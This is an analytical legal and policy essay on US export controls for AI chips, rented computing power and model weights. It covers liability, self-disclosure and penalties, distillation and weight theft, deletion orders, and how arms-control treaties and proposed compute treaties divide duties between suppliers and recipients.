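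Lutnick relied on two powers, and Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds his use of both novel. One was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. That risk was plausible for a model that is good at hacking, but the order also covered Canadians, Germans and everyone else who was not a US citizen or resident.

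The second was section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act, on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert quoted in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) said the department had never used this power before. Section 4817 lets the department impose a control by informing a single company, but only for technologies that officials have identified through a process that includes public comment. The government could point to a 2018 request for comments that listed AI in general, but Lutnick acted three days after Fable's release.

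Both powers also require an export, reexport or transfer. The government's case was strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees, because some of them could presumably see weights or source code. It was much weaker for a customer in Toronto who saw only the model's answers. Export rules assume a discrete transfer from one party to another, as *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* (Tech Policy Press) points out, but anyone can use an online model at any time. The government can answer that an adversary gains a hacking model's abilities by using it, even without a copy. That is a good reason for Congress to extend the law. The Remote Access Security Act, which would extend it for items subject to the EAR, has passed the House, according to the Associated Press (2026), but has not become law.

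Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick to explain the department's legal authority, according to the Office of Congressman Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down. The government withdrew the order before any court decided whether it was lawful.

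If Anthropic had kept serving foreigners, it would have been the obvious defendant, but its business customers might also have been at risk. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that a company can give foreign staff access to a restricted model through its own internal tools, including tools that switch automatically to the latest model. If a Canadian employee of a Texas software company had used such a tool, then on the government's theory the company would have released the model to a foreign person. But an "is informed" letter binds the company that receives it, so BIS would probably have had to show that the Texas company knowingly helped with a violation.

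The government has also influenced access without legally requiring anything. An executive order of June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary review of powerful models before release. *License to model* (HSF Kramer, 2026) describes the review as backed by the threat of export controls. At the government's request, OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 and gave it first to a small group of vetted partners, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. A developer that refuses such a request breaks no law, but the June letter showed that Commerce could respond with export controls.

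### Company bans and distillation

Developers had restricted access before the government did. In 2024 OpenAI began blocking API traffic from countries it does not serve, including China. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than 50 percent owned by firms headquartered in countries it does not serve, wherever those companies operate.

These bans are contract terms. A Chinese-owned startup in Singapore that lies about its owners to open an account breaks its contract and may commit fraud. But on BIS's traditional view, the startup receives nothing subject to the EAR, so neither it nor the developer commits an export violation. The developer can close the account and sue, but the government has no chip or model file to trace.

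The best-documented breach involves distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. The developer can gain some of the stronger model's abilities this way without seeing its weights. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges, in breach of its terms and its ban on access from China.

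Anthropic responded mainly with technical measures. It tightened checks on new accounts, improved its detection of suspicious patterns and shared its findings with other developers, cloud companies and authorities. The evidence came from Anthropic's own records, so a court would have to test it before holding the labs liable.

A developer would find it difficult to sue over distillation. The clearest claim is breach of contract, because developers' terms usually forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers. But those terms bind only people who agree to them, and a lab that buys access from an intermediary may not have done so. Copyright offers little help, since US law does not protect text without a human author. It would also be hard to call the answers trade secrets, because the developer sells them to the public.

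Export law is also poorly suited to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. An answer about chip manufacturing might contain controlled technology, but millions of ordinary answers about programming would not, even if together they let a rival copy a valuable skill. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party lists the extraction of "frontier capabilities" among the ways Chinese actors acquire what they need for AI. Unless Congress forbids distillation, a rival that distills a model will mostly be liable to the developer, and the developer will be liable to no one.

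### Stolen weights

If a hacker copies model weights from a server in California to one in China, the hacker, not the developer, has exported them. BIS could look to section 764.2(b), which forbids "permitting" a violation, but that word suggests allowing the act, and a company with poor security has not allowed the theft.

US prosecutors have better laws than the EAR for charging someone who steals a model. Under the Economic Espionage Act, stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government carries up to 15 years in prison, whether or not the secrets need an export license. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, under this law for taking files about the company's AI supercomputers. The files were not model weights, but the same charges would fit an employee who stole weights.

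An insider can also commit an export violation by giving someone else the means to take the file. The EAR treat a password like the technology it unlocks if the person who hands it over knows that the recipient will use it to obtain that technology without a required license. An employee who sends Zhipu a login to the weights would therefore be treated the same as one who sends the weights.

A developer whose model weights are stolen is more likely to face penalties from a state than from BIS. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft. A developer that does not follow its published plan can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

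SB 53's reporting duty is narrower. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. Under that definition, a lab that discovered a foreign intelligence service had copied its best model could have no duty to tell California, at least until someone was hurt. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires reports within 72 hours. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered thefts that clearly increased the risk of serious harm, even if no one was injured, but later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

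## Does returning the chips or cutting off access cure the violation?

US export law has no general cure, which is a remedy that removes liability for a violation. A company that is liable generally remains liable even if it gets its servers back or closes the customer's account. BIS may lower the penalty, sometimes to nothing, for a company that stops, reports and repairs the violation, but the company has no right to a reduction.

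### Ending a violation, undoing harm and erasing liability

An unlicensed export is complete when the goods leave the country. If the server maker in the Malaysian example gets its 100 servers back after a month, it has still made the export, and BIS generally has five years from the shipment to bring a civil case. In *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013), the Supreme Court held that this time limit runs from the violation, not from the day the government discovers it.

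The server maker can still avoid new violations of General Prohibition 10, for example by not repairing or reselling the servers. An operator that has knowingly given a Chinese company too much computing power can end the forbidden rental by closing the account. Read literally, though, General Prohibition 10 still covers the machines afterward, because a violation has occurred in connection with them. The operator would be safer asking BIS before renting the same GPUs to another customer, such as a Japanese university.

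Returning chips undoes only part of the harm. Suppose the 100 servers reach China and come back after 30 days. At full speed, their 800 H100s can perform about 2 × 10^24 operations in that time, more than six times what OpenAI needed to train GPT-3, its leading language model of 2020. Real training runs are slower, but even at a third of full speed the buyer could train two such models and keep them after returning the chips. The return would still be worthwhile, because if the servers would otherwise have run for five years, the buyer loses all but the first month of use.

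An operator can cut off rented computing power much faster than anyone can ship servers back, so it can stop the harm sooner. However, the tenant keeps the results of any computing it has already done.

A supplier has hardly any time to stop a transfer of model weights. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in a little over two hours. After that, the supplier has no reliable way to check that the recipient has deleted every copy.

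| | Does it prevent further violations? | Does it undo the harm? | Does it erase liability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning chips to the United States | Yes, if BIS is notified | It prevents future use, but the recipient keeps its results | No |
| Cutting off rented computing power | It ends the rental, but the operator may need permission to keep using the machines | It prevents future use, but the recipient keeps its results | No |
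| Deleting model weights | Yes, for the copies deleted | Only if no copy remains | No |

### Sending a server home, or repairing it where it is

Until September 2024, only a company that had disclosed its own violation could use BIS's procedure for getting permission to deal with an unlawfully exported item, which left out companies that merely held the item. BIS's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024) opened the procedure to anyone who notifies the agency of a violation.

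Under the same rule, returning a disclosed item to the United States now requires only a notice to the director of BIS's enforcement office. The holder does not have to wait for an answer, although BIS's guidance page, *Voluntary Self-Disclosure*, suggests otherwise because it still describes a presumption that the agency will authorize such returns. Once the item is back, its owner can use or sell it like any other item, but needs a license to export it again if the new sale requires one.

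Suppose the Malaysian operator has moved ten servers to Thailand without a license. It can notify BIS and ship them to California, because notice is enough for a return to the United States. It needs BIS's authorization to ship them back to Malaysia or sell them in Thailand. Returning servers from Malaysia to the United States may also require a Malaysian permit.

Leaving a server in place can be riskier than returning it. Suppose the server maker learns that its shipment to Malaysia needed a license, and then a cooling fail fails in one of the servers. If its technician replaces the fan, the company has serviced an item with knowledge of a violation, which General Prohibition 10 forbids. Because the repair is worth very little, the flat maximum penalty of $374,474 applies, and ten such repairs could bring penalties of up to $3.7 million. Unplugging the servers would not fully solve the problem,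 because General Prohibition 10 also covers storing them.

The company therefore has to write to BIS's Office of Exporter Services and list each activity it wants to carry out. BIS stresses that applicants should be specific, so a company that asks only to store the machines should not assume it may repair them. BIS reviews the request under the licensing policy for the violated rule and sets itself no deadline. Once BIS approves an activity, carrying it out is no longer a violation. BIS states in a note to the regulation that this permission does not absolve the company of the violation it disclosed.

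The innocent hospital that bought a smuggled server can also use this procedure. BIS will not classify its letter as a self-disclosure if the hospital does not believe it committed a violation itself.

### What a company gets for reporting itself

A company begins a voluntary self-disclosure by sending BIS a short notice. For a significant violation, it then has 180 days to send a full account, and BIS recommends reviewing the previous five years of exports. BIS generally closes minor cases or sends a warning letter within 60 days. Sending an AI chip to a restricted party would probably not count as minor, because BIS treats harm to national security as an aggravating factor.

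If unlicensed goods are still on their way, BIS wants the company to contact it promptly, without waiting to prepare a written notice. An early call can help more than any later remedy because agents may be able to stop the shipment before it reaches the buyer.

A disclosure also earns credit only if BIS receives it before a US agency has learned substantially the same information from another source and begun an inquiry. A company that reports a customer after BIS agents have visited the data center has probably disclosed too late, though BIS can still reward its cooperation. The company's senior management must also have authorized the disclosure, so an engineer who writes to BIS privately does not earn credit for the employer.

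Companies generally have no duty to report their own violations. Since 2024, however, BIS's penalty guidelines have treated it as an aggravating factor if a company finds a significant violation and deliberately doesn't disclose it. According to the trade newsletter WTTL, Matthew Axelrod, then BIS's head of export enforcement, called the choice a "risk calculus" in which disclosure reduces the penalty and silence risks increasing it.

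Disclosure does not guarantee leniency. Companies have no enforceable right to it under the regulation, and BIS can refer the case to the Justice Department. Under a 2024 policy of the department's National Security Division, a company can generally avoid prosecution if it reports a potential crime directly to the division, cooperates and fixes the problem. Reporting only to BIS is not enough. That year the division declined to prosecute the chemicals company MilliporeSigma, which had reported that a salesperson helped a buyer send biochemicals to China under false pretenses. Prosecutors charged the salesperson and the buyer.

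BIS takes the view that a company that files a disclosure knows a violation may have occurred, so General Prohibition 10 applies to its further dealings with the goods. A server maker that reports a shipment and sends spare parts for those servers the next day may have committed a second violation. It should request permission for such dealings when it discloses.

### How large the fine might be

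BIS calculates settlements under its *Guidance on Charging and Penalty Determinations in Settlement of Administrative Enforcement Cases*. The head of its enforcement office first decides whether a case is "egregious", meaning particularly serious, based mainly on willfulness, awareness and harm. The base penalty depends on that decision and on whether the company disclosed the violation.

For the $30 million shipment to Malaysia, with its statutory maximum of $60 million, the base penalties are as follows.

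| | Company disclosed the violation | Company did not disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Up to $15 million | Up to $30 million |
| Egregious | Up to $30 million | Up to $60 million |

A company that knowingly broke the rules but reported itself can start from the same penalty figure as one that made an honest mistake and did not report it.

BIS then adjusts the figure based on whether the company stopped the conduct immediately, found the cause, informed senior management and improved its controls. It also considers whether it would have granted a license if the company had applied. This last factor would help a server maker whose Malaysian customer served only Malaysian companies, but probably not one whose customer served a Chinese AI lab.

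Suppose BIS starts at $15 million and takes off 40 percent because the company quickly halted shipments, retrieved the servers and retrained its staff, for a fine of $9 million. If the company had kept quiet and changed nothing, BIS could start at $30 million and add 20 percent for the silence, for a total of $36 million. These percentages are only illustrations. BIS used to publish ranges for some reductions, such as up to 25 percent for a first violation, but removed them in 2024 because companies had assumed they were entitled to the reductions.

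The 2024 changes matter most for expensive goods such as AI servers. Previously, the base penalty for a disclosed violation that was not egregious could not exceed $125,000, however large the sale. The ceiling for a $30 million shipment is now $15 million. BIS removed the old cap because it thought the amount was too low to deter companies in large transactions.

As of August 26, 2026, BIS had not amended the guidelines since then, and they still list the flat maximum for 2024. The November 2026 rule amended ten parts of the EAR, but not those containing the disclosure rules and the penalty guidelines.

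For a rental, stopping early may also reduce the maximum penalty. The guidelines generally use the value of a lease of US-origin items as the transaction value. Suppose an operator rents out the 800 GPUs for a year at $2.50 per GPU-hour, a contract worth $17.5 million, and ends the rental after 30 days, having earned $1.44 million. The statutory maximum is $2.88 million if BIS uses the amount earned, and about $35 million if it uses the whole contract. If BIS treats the rental as a transfer of the machines, it could argue for using their market value instead. The guidelines were written for leases of equipment, and BIS has not explained how it will value computing power.

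### The grace periods in the November 2026 rule

Operators that were already above the threshold must get a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, to keep serving their restricted tenants. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that applying by then is not enough. Getting a license in time could be difficult, since Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that BIS had become slower on average at processing applications. An operator that has no answer by the deadline must cut off its restricted tenants or risk new export restrictions.

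An operator that ends the rental before the deadline does not need a license under this provision. This is the closest thing to a cure in the rule, but it mostly protects conduct that was lawful under the old rules. Section 744.24 did not exist before November 19, so an earlier rental could not have violated it.

The 90 days also do not cover new business. If a Chinese tenant had 700 H100s on November 18 and wants 100 more in December, the tenant was not above the threshold when BIS published the rule, so the operator needs a license before it agrees. A server maker that knows a data center has an existing tenant above the threshold needs a license to send it more machines, even during the operator's 90 days. If the operator's GPUs were smuggled, General Prohibition 10 applies to them throughout the 90 days.

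A separate clause covers goods in transit. According to WilmerHale, shipments that were en route on the publication date can proceed under the old rules if they are completed within 30 days, by December 19, 2026. For example, servers that left Los Angeles for Malaysia by sea on November 17 qualify if they arrive by then, but servers still in the warehouse on November 19 do not, even if the customer had paid for them. The clause only preserves the old rules, so it does not help a supplier whose shipment already needed a license under them, for instance because the buyer had a Chinese parent.

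BIS offers no grace period for older sales. In the preamble, as quoted by Holland & Knight, it says companies that violated its reading of section 744.23 "should submit a voluntary self disclosure". It does not promise them lower penalties than the guidelines already allow, or set a date after which it will stop looking for such cases.

This puts a server maker that knowingly supplied an independent cloud company with a mainly Chinese user in 2024 in a difficult position. It has a good argument that it had no fair warning of BIS's reading. But the guidelines define an "apparent violation" to include a possible one, so if BIS's reading prevails, BIS could treat deciding not to disclose as an aggravating factor. If the company does disclose, it may have to stop servicing the servers until BIS gives permission. It can report the facts and still dispute that they amount to a violation, because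 it only has to certify that its statements are true.

Disclosure makes more sense for a company that sold through a front for a Chinese buyer, because it has no such argument and would lose the credit for disclosing if BIS found the sale first.

### What happened to companies that stopped, reported or kept quiet

Most companies that report their own violations are not fined. The law firm Troutman notes that, according to BIS, nearly all past disclosures ended in no action or a warning letter. BIS does not ordinarily publish those outcomes, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the violations were.

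The disclosed cases that ended in fines mostly involved China, Russia or semiconductors. Integra, the transistor maker that had missed a change in the rules on Russia, paid $3.3 million on sales of $6.67 million, almost half their value. Half is the maximum base penalty for a disclosed case that is not egregious. GlobalFoundries, the US foundry, paid about 3 percent of the value of much larger sales to a listed Chinese company. Both had cooperated with BIS.

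Exyte, a German company that builds chip factories, fared worse. Its Shanghai subsidiary was involved in 13 transfers of goods within China to a listed subsidiary of the foundry SMIC. The goods, which included flowmeters and pressure transmitters, were worth about $2.8 million. BIS alleged that Exyte's subsidiary knew who the user was but did not realize that a transfer inside China could need a license. Exyte investigated and reported itself, and BIS fined it $1.5 million. Because the fine was slightly more than half the value of the goods, BIS must have either treated the case as egregious or raised the base penalty. Troutman warns that if BIS becomes harsher on companies that come forward, more of them may deal with violations internally.

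Bosch paid BIS about $36 million for supplying Huawei. The Justice Department declined to prosecute, citing the company's self-disclosure, cooperation and "timely remediation", according to Miller Chevalier.

Applied Materials paid a penalty of twice the value of its sales, the statutory maximum. Its compliance staff had wrongly concluded that assembling equipment in South Korea took the equipment outside the EAR. Under the penalty guidelines, the penalty starts at the statutory maximum only in an egregious case that the company has not disclosed, although aggravating factors can raise it in other cases.

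Two rivals of the disk drive maker Seagate stopped supplying Huawei when the rules changed in 2020. Seagate kept selling, took over much of their business, and paid $300 million after BIS charged it with violations. The rivals had no such violations to cure. Cadence stopped much later, and then broke General Prohibition 10 with its transfer to the chip company Phytium.

No public case yet shows how BIS will treat a data center operator that cuts off a restricted tenant and reports itself. Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed is the nearest comparison, but it did not recover any chips Megaspeed already had or end the government's investigation.

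### Orders to delete a model

If a Chinese company trains a model on unlawfully supplied GPUs, it still has the model after its access is cut off. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has dealt with a similar problem by ordering companies to delete models they built with unlawfully used data.

In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, after alleging that the company had misled users about its use of face recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos and videos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a case about an app that had collected children's data without their parents' consent. It had to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it, and pay $1.5 million. In 2023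 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete face recognition images and the algorithms built with them, and to tell other companies that had received the images to do the same.

These orders undo more of the harm than returning a chip does, because the company loses what it made with the unlawful input. They do not erase liability, though. WW, for example, still had to pay.

It would be hard for BIS to order a company to delete a model trained on restricted chips. The civil sanctions in its regulations are fines, the loss of export privileges and exclusion from practice before the agency. BIS also no longer controls model weights merely because a foreign company trained them on American chips. It could try to secure deletion in a settlement, in return for suspending an order that denies the company export privileges. An operator in Singapore that needs more Nvidia GPUs might agree to delete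 its own models, but a lab in Beijing that has no access to American chips would have less to lose by refusing.

It would also be harder to prove that a model came from the violation. Everalbum's records could show which photos it had used for training, but a model's weights contain no reliable trace of the machines that produced them. BIS would need the operator's logs to connect a particular model to a particular cluster of GPUs. A court could punish an American company that lied about deleting a model, but neither the FTC nor BIS could easily check whether a copy in China had been deleted. The recipient might also have used the model to train another one before deleting it.

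### Should a prompt shut-off protect the operator?

A safe harbor is a rule that protects a company from liability if it takes certain steps. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, for example, a website that hosts users' files is generally not liable for damages over pirated copies if it did not know about them and removes them promptly after learning of them. A similar rule could protect an operator that cuts off a restricted tenant soon after discovering it and reports it to BIS.

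The main argument for such a rule is that operators would act faster. The 800 GPUs in the hypothetical sale provide 19,200 GPU-hours a day, which the tenant can keep using while the operator consults lawyers. An operator that discovers a Chinese parent company behind a customer must now weigh the benefit of reporting it against the risk of a fine or criminal referral. It would have less reason to hesitate if it knew that a prompt report would protect it. BIS would learn the names of front companies sooner and could warn other operators about them.

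Predictability is another argument. Most companies that report themselves to BIS already avoid a fine, but the agency can change that practice at any time. Troutman notes that BIS has recently lost nearly all of its most experienced senior staff. An operator cannot be sure that new officials will be as lenient.

A safe harbor could, however, give operators less reason to check customers before accepting them. An operator could accept a doubtful customer and shut it off only when someone asked questions. In 30 days, the customer could finish a useful training run and the operator would have earned $1.44 million. Copyright law is an imperfect comparison, because taking down a pirated film stops the website from spreading it further, while a customer that is cut off keeps whatever it has trained. A sudden shut-off can also alert a smuggler before investigators have traced the money or found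 the rest of the chips.

An operator that checked its customers and was deceived has the best claim to a safe harbor but needs it least, because it has not violated section 744.24. A safe harbor would mainly help an operator that BIS can accuse of knowledge, for example because a technician saw the parent company's name in an email that never reached the managers. It would do less for a server maker that shipped to Malaysia without a license, because server makers usually have no way to shut anything off.

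Full immunity would therefore be too generous, but there is a good case for a guaranteed limit on the penalty. BIS could promise to seek no more than the income from the rental if the operator had made the required checks beforehand, cut off the tenant within a few days of the first credible warning, reported it before any government inquiry and handed over its logs. Honest operators would then know the most they could owe. The limit would not apply to an operator that took the customer in bad faith. If investigators needed the account to stay open, BIS could delay the shut-off by giving the operator written permission to continue. The operator's report should not protect the tenant, because the tenant knew from the beginning who its parent company was.

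## How do arms-control treaties split duties between supplier and recipient?

No treaty restricts AI chips as such. In treaties on nuclear and conventional weapons, governments promise not to supply certain items and sometimes also not to accept them. Each government must enforce those promises against companies through its own law. International law does not normally treat a private smuggler's acts as the state's own, so a company can commit a crime without its government breaking a treaty.

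### A promise not to supply and a promise not to receive

The United Nations' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which opened for signature in 1968, divides its members into nuclear-weapon states, which had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and all others. In Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. In Article II, the other members promise not to receive them from anyone. Both promises cover indirect transfers, so sending a weapon through a third country would still break both.

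If a nuclear-weapon state gave a bomb to a non-nuclear-weapon member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the supplier would break Article I and the recipient would break Article II. Neither could excuse itself by blaming the other, and the recipient would be in breach even if its supplier had never joined the treaty. Neither article mentions knowledge. That hardly matters for a finished bomb, since no state would receive one unknowingly. It matters more for Article I's ban on helping another state make a bomb, because a supplier could ship machine tools without knowing they would be used for that purpose.

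Ordinary nuclear trade, covered by Article III, is closer to the chip trade because the same material can serve peaceful and military purposes. Members without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all their peaceful nuclear activities. Every member promises not to supply those states with nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for making or using it, unless safeguards will cover the material. The supplier must confirm that safeguards apply, and IAEA inspectors then check what the recipient does. A server maker selling to a foreign data center has no such inspectors.

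Recipients also get something in return, because Article IV of the NPT gives members a right to take part in exchanges of peaceful nuclear technology. China, however, has never promised to refuse American chips, and the United States offers it nothing for doing without them. A chip treaty modeled on the NPT would need that promise, and it is hard to see what would persuade China to make it when it wants the chips themselves.

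The NPT sets no penalty for a breach and does not require a state to give back what it obtained. Under Article X, a member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and kept its reactor and plutonium.

### What the exporting government knows

The United Nations' *Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) covers conventional weapons, from warships to rifles, and places most duties on the exporting government. China joined in 2020. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.

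Article 6 of the Arms Trade Treaty requires a government to refuse a transfer, whatever the benefits of the sale, if it has "knowledge at the time of authorization" that the arms would be used for genocide, attacks on civilians or other war crimes. A government without such knowledge must still assess the dangers under Article 7, and must refuse if it finds an "overriding risk" of serious harm, such as grave violations of human rights. Article 6 also forbids transfers that would breach a government's other treaties. Control Arms (2026), a campaign coalition, advises governments that these may include treaties on corruption and organized crime.

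These tests apply when the government grants the license. Suppose it licenses artillery shells in March and learns in June that the buyer is shelling civilians. It would have to refuse a new license, but the treaty only encourages it to reassess the old one. General Prohibition 10 is stricter with companies that learn of a violation after a sale.

The importing government has duties too. Article 8 requires it to ensure that the exporting government can get relevant information on request, which may include documents naming the end user. Article 11 requires every government involved in a transfer to take measures to prevent diversion. The exporting government must also assess the risk beforehand, and any member that detects a diversion must take "appropriate measures", such as warning other governments, examining the diverted shipment and investigating.

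The Arms Trade Treaty never defines diversion. Wood (2020), in *The Arms Trade Treaty*, a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute and its partners, argues that a definition should not depend entirely on whether a government authorized the transfer. If Malaysia permitted a company to send servers containing restricted chips to China, for example, Malaysia would regard the shipment as lawful, but the United States would still call it diversion.

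A chip treaty that copied Article 11 would require Malaysia to act if it found servers leaving for China. Malaysia would break the treaty if it did nothing, but not merely because a smuggler had succeeded. The server maker in the hypothetical sale to Malaysia is in a worse position because it is strictly liable. Article 11 may also be the easiest provision to adapt, because Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand could accept this duty without China's agreement.

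### When a state helps another state break the law

A government can also be responsible for helping another government break international law, even if no treaty mentions that kind of help. Article 16 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) sets the general rule. The helper must know the circumstances of the act, and the act must be one that would also be wrongful if the helper committed it.

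The International Law Commission (2007), the UN body that drafted the articles, adds in its commentary that the helper must intend to facilitate the act and contribute significantly to it. The helper is responsible only for its own contribution. If the act would clearly have happened anyway, the helper does not have to compensate for the act itself.

Governments disagreed about how much a state that helps another should have to know. According to a United Nations compilation of their comments, the Netherlands wanted to include a state that "should have known", while Britain and the United States wanted a narrow reading. The Dutch wording was not adopted. In *Aiding and Assisting* (2016), a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, Moynihan says that actual or near-certain knowledge or willful blindness is enough, but that a state has no general duty to make inquiries. The *Guiding Principles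 on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (2023), a later proposal by legal scholars, returns to "knew or should have known".

Moynihan reads the test for states as narrower than the EAR's "high probability" standard. The two are more alike on collective knowledge, since Moynihan argues that a state knows anything known to an official whose acts count as the state's own.

Moynihan gives the example of a state that donates ten jeeps to another country's police for traffic duty, which frees other jeeps for an unlawful attack on rebels. Moynihan doubts that the donation contributes significantly enough to the attack to make the donor responsible. By the same reasoning, a government that lets a Chinese company rent GPUs for video recommendations would probably not be responsible for what the company does with other GPUs that this frees up.

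Article 16 does not apply to most chip diversion, though. International law does not forbid China from buying GPUs or training models, so a country that lets the chips through is not helping China break it. Malaysia might displease the United States by tolerating the trade, but it would not owe the United States anything under Article 16.

North Korea is an exception. A 2017 UN Security Council resolution forbids all states to supply it with goods in the customs categories that include computers. A government that knowingly let AI servers through to North Korea would break its own duty to enforce the ban. The International Law Commission also lists helping another state evade Security Council sanctions as an example of unlawful aid. A case could still be difficult to bring, because the International Court of Justice will not rule on a helper's responsibility if it would first have to judge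 a state that is not a party to the case.

Moynihan notes that a state that stops helping once it learns the facts does not admit by stopping that its earlier help was unlawful. If that help was unlawful, Article 31 of the United Nations articles also requires the state to make full reparation for the injury. One form of reparation is restitution, which means restoring the situation that existed before. A state therefore owes the return of the goods because it is responsible, and, as under US export law, returning them does not cancel that responsibility.

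### Calling nuclear material back

Two nuclear arrangements do explicitly provide for the return of supplied items as a remedy. The first is Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, the agency's founding agreement. If inspectors find that a state has broken its undertakings, the Board of Governors, made up of member governments, must tell the state to correct the problem at once and must report the state to the agency's members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does not fully correct the problem within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off assistance and "call for the return" of materials and equipment supplied to it.

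A state that corrects the problem in time can avoid those two sanctions, but not the report. The Board can call for items to be returned but cannot seize them, and a state that has already ignored one demand may well ignore another.

The second remedy lets the supplier demand its exports back. The United States must have a cooperation agreement under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act before it exports reactors or reactor fuel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2026). Agreements with states that have no nuclear weapons must normally give the United States the right to demand the return of its materials and equipment if the partner explodes a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards. The US Code's *Title 42* extends this right to special nuclear material, such as plutonium, that the partner has produced with those exports.

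The cooperation agreement with India, signed in 2008, also requires the country that takes items back to pay their fair market value and the costs of removing them. US export law is less generous to an innocent hospital that ends up with a smuggled server.

Neither power to call items back appears ever to have been used. The IAEA's Board cut technical aid to Iran in 2007, after the Security Council had restricted that aid, but Article XII.C treats cutting aid and calling items back as separate remedies. Nuclear items have been recovered by other means. After the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA removed Iraq's highly enriched uranium under a Security Council resolution. Libya agreed with the United States and Britain in 2003 to give up its secret weapons program, and sent its centrifuge equipment to the United States.

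The Board still found in 2004 that Libya had broken its safeguards agreement, but it praised Libya's cooperation and reported the matter to the Security Council for information only. Libya's cooperation therefore mitigated the consequences of the breach but did not cure it, much as BIS offers mitigation to a company that reports itself.

### What proposed AI treaties ask of each party

Several researchers have proposed treaties that would control AI through computing power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes Haydn Belfield's proposal for a "Secure Chips Agreement" modeled on the NPT. A state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of advanced AI. This resembles the NPT's safeguards rule more than its ban on transferring weapons. Supplying states would check for a certificate, and the importing state would be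 responsible for its own companies. Robert Trager and colleagues also want an international body to certify states. States could then refuse to trade in certain AI products and inputs with those that fail.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) gives tasks to more of the supply chain. States would limit chip production and exports, a registry would record who holds the chips, and sellers of chips or computing power would check their customers. Authorities could seize illicit chips and fine data centers after a violation. But the paper's outline of enforcement does not distinguish a data center that knew about the violation from one that was deceived, or mention whether surrendering the chips would reduce the fine.

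The treaty described in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) would put most of the duties on AI developers. Above a certain amount of training computation, a developer would have to undergo audits of its models, security and management, and a network of government AI safety institutes could order it to pause. The paper's summary of the treaty focuses on how dangerous the model is. It does not address fault or cure, such as who would be responsible if the developer had obtained its chips unlawfully, or whether stopping early would count in the developer's favor.

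The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. The 800 H100s in the hypothetical sale could in theory reach the lowest in 21 minutes and the highest in about 146 days. These thresholds count total computation, whereas the TPP threshold in the November 2026 rule measures speed. A tenant with 700 H100s could therefore stay under the American limit and still perform 10^24 operations, the threshold that Trager and colleagues suggest, in 17 days. To enforce such a threshold, operators would have to keep a running total for each customer and share it with one another, because a customer could otherwise split its work between them.

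### Uranium can go back, but a computation cannot

Compute, like uranium, suits a treaty in some ways. Ansari lists three reasons researchers give for regulating it: a large training run needs a physical site that others can detect, suppliers can withhold chips, and regulators can measure computing power. Inspectors can also count chips, but they need to check more than boxes and labels, as the replica servers in the Super Micro case show.

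The resemblance is weaker once someone uses the item. A reactor leaves plutonium behind, and inspectors can estimate how much from the reactor's operating history. The nearest equivalent for a GPU is the trained model, which the recipient keeps after returning the chip. To trace the model, inspectors would have to rely on logs that the operator may have reasons to alter.

A treaty that banned only shipments would miss rented computing power, because the hardware does not have to enter the recipient's country. The NPT is a useful model because it bans transferring control over a nuclear weapon as well as the weapon itself. The United States has long maintained that it can keep nuclear weapons in allied countries without breaking the treaty, because it retains control of them. A chip treaty could forbid giving a restricted state control over a large amount of computing power, wherever the machines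 are. That would avoid the question of whether a rental is an export, but the parties would still have to agree on when a renter controls a machine.

Some researchers hope to make recalling chips unnecessary. Ansari describes designs for chips that stop working when a usage allowance runs out. A supplier could refuse to renew a diverted chip's allowance, without needing the recipient's help to recover the chip. But Ansari finds that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least developed. The paper cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four years for chips with these features to become sufficiently widespread. The features would not affect chips already in use.

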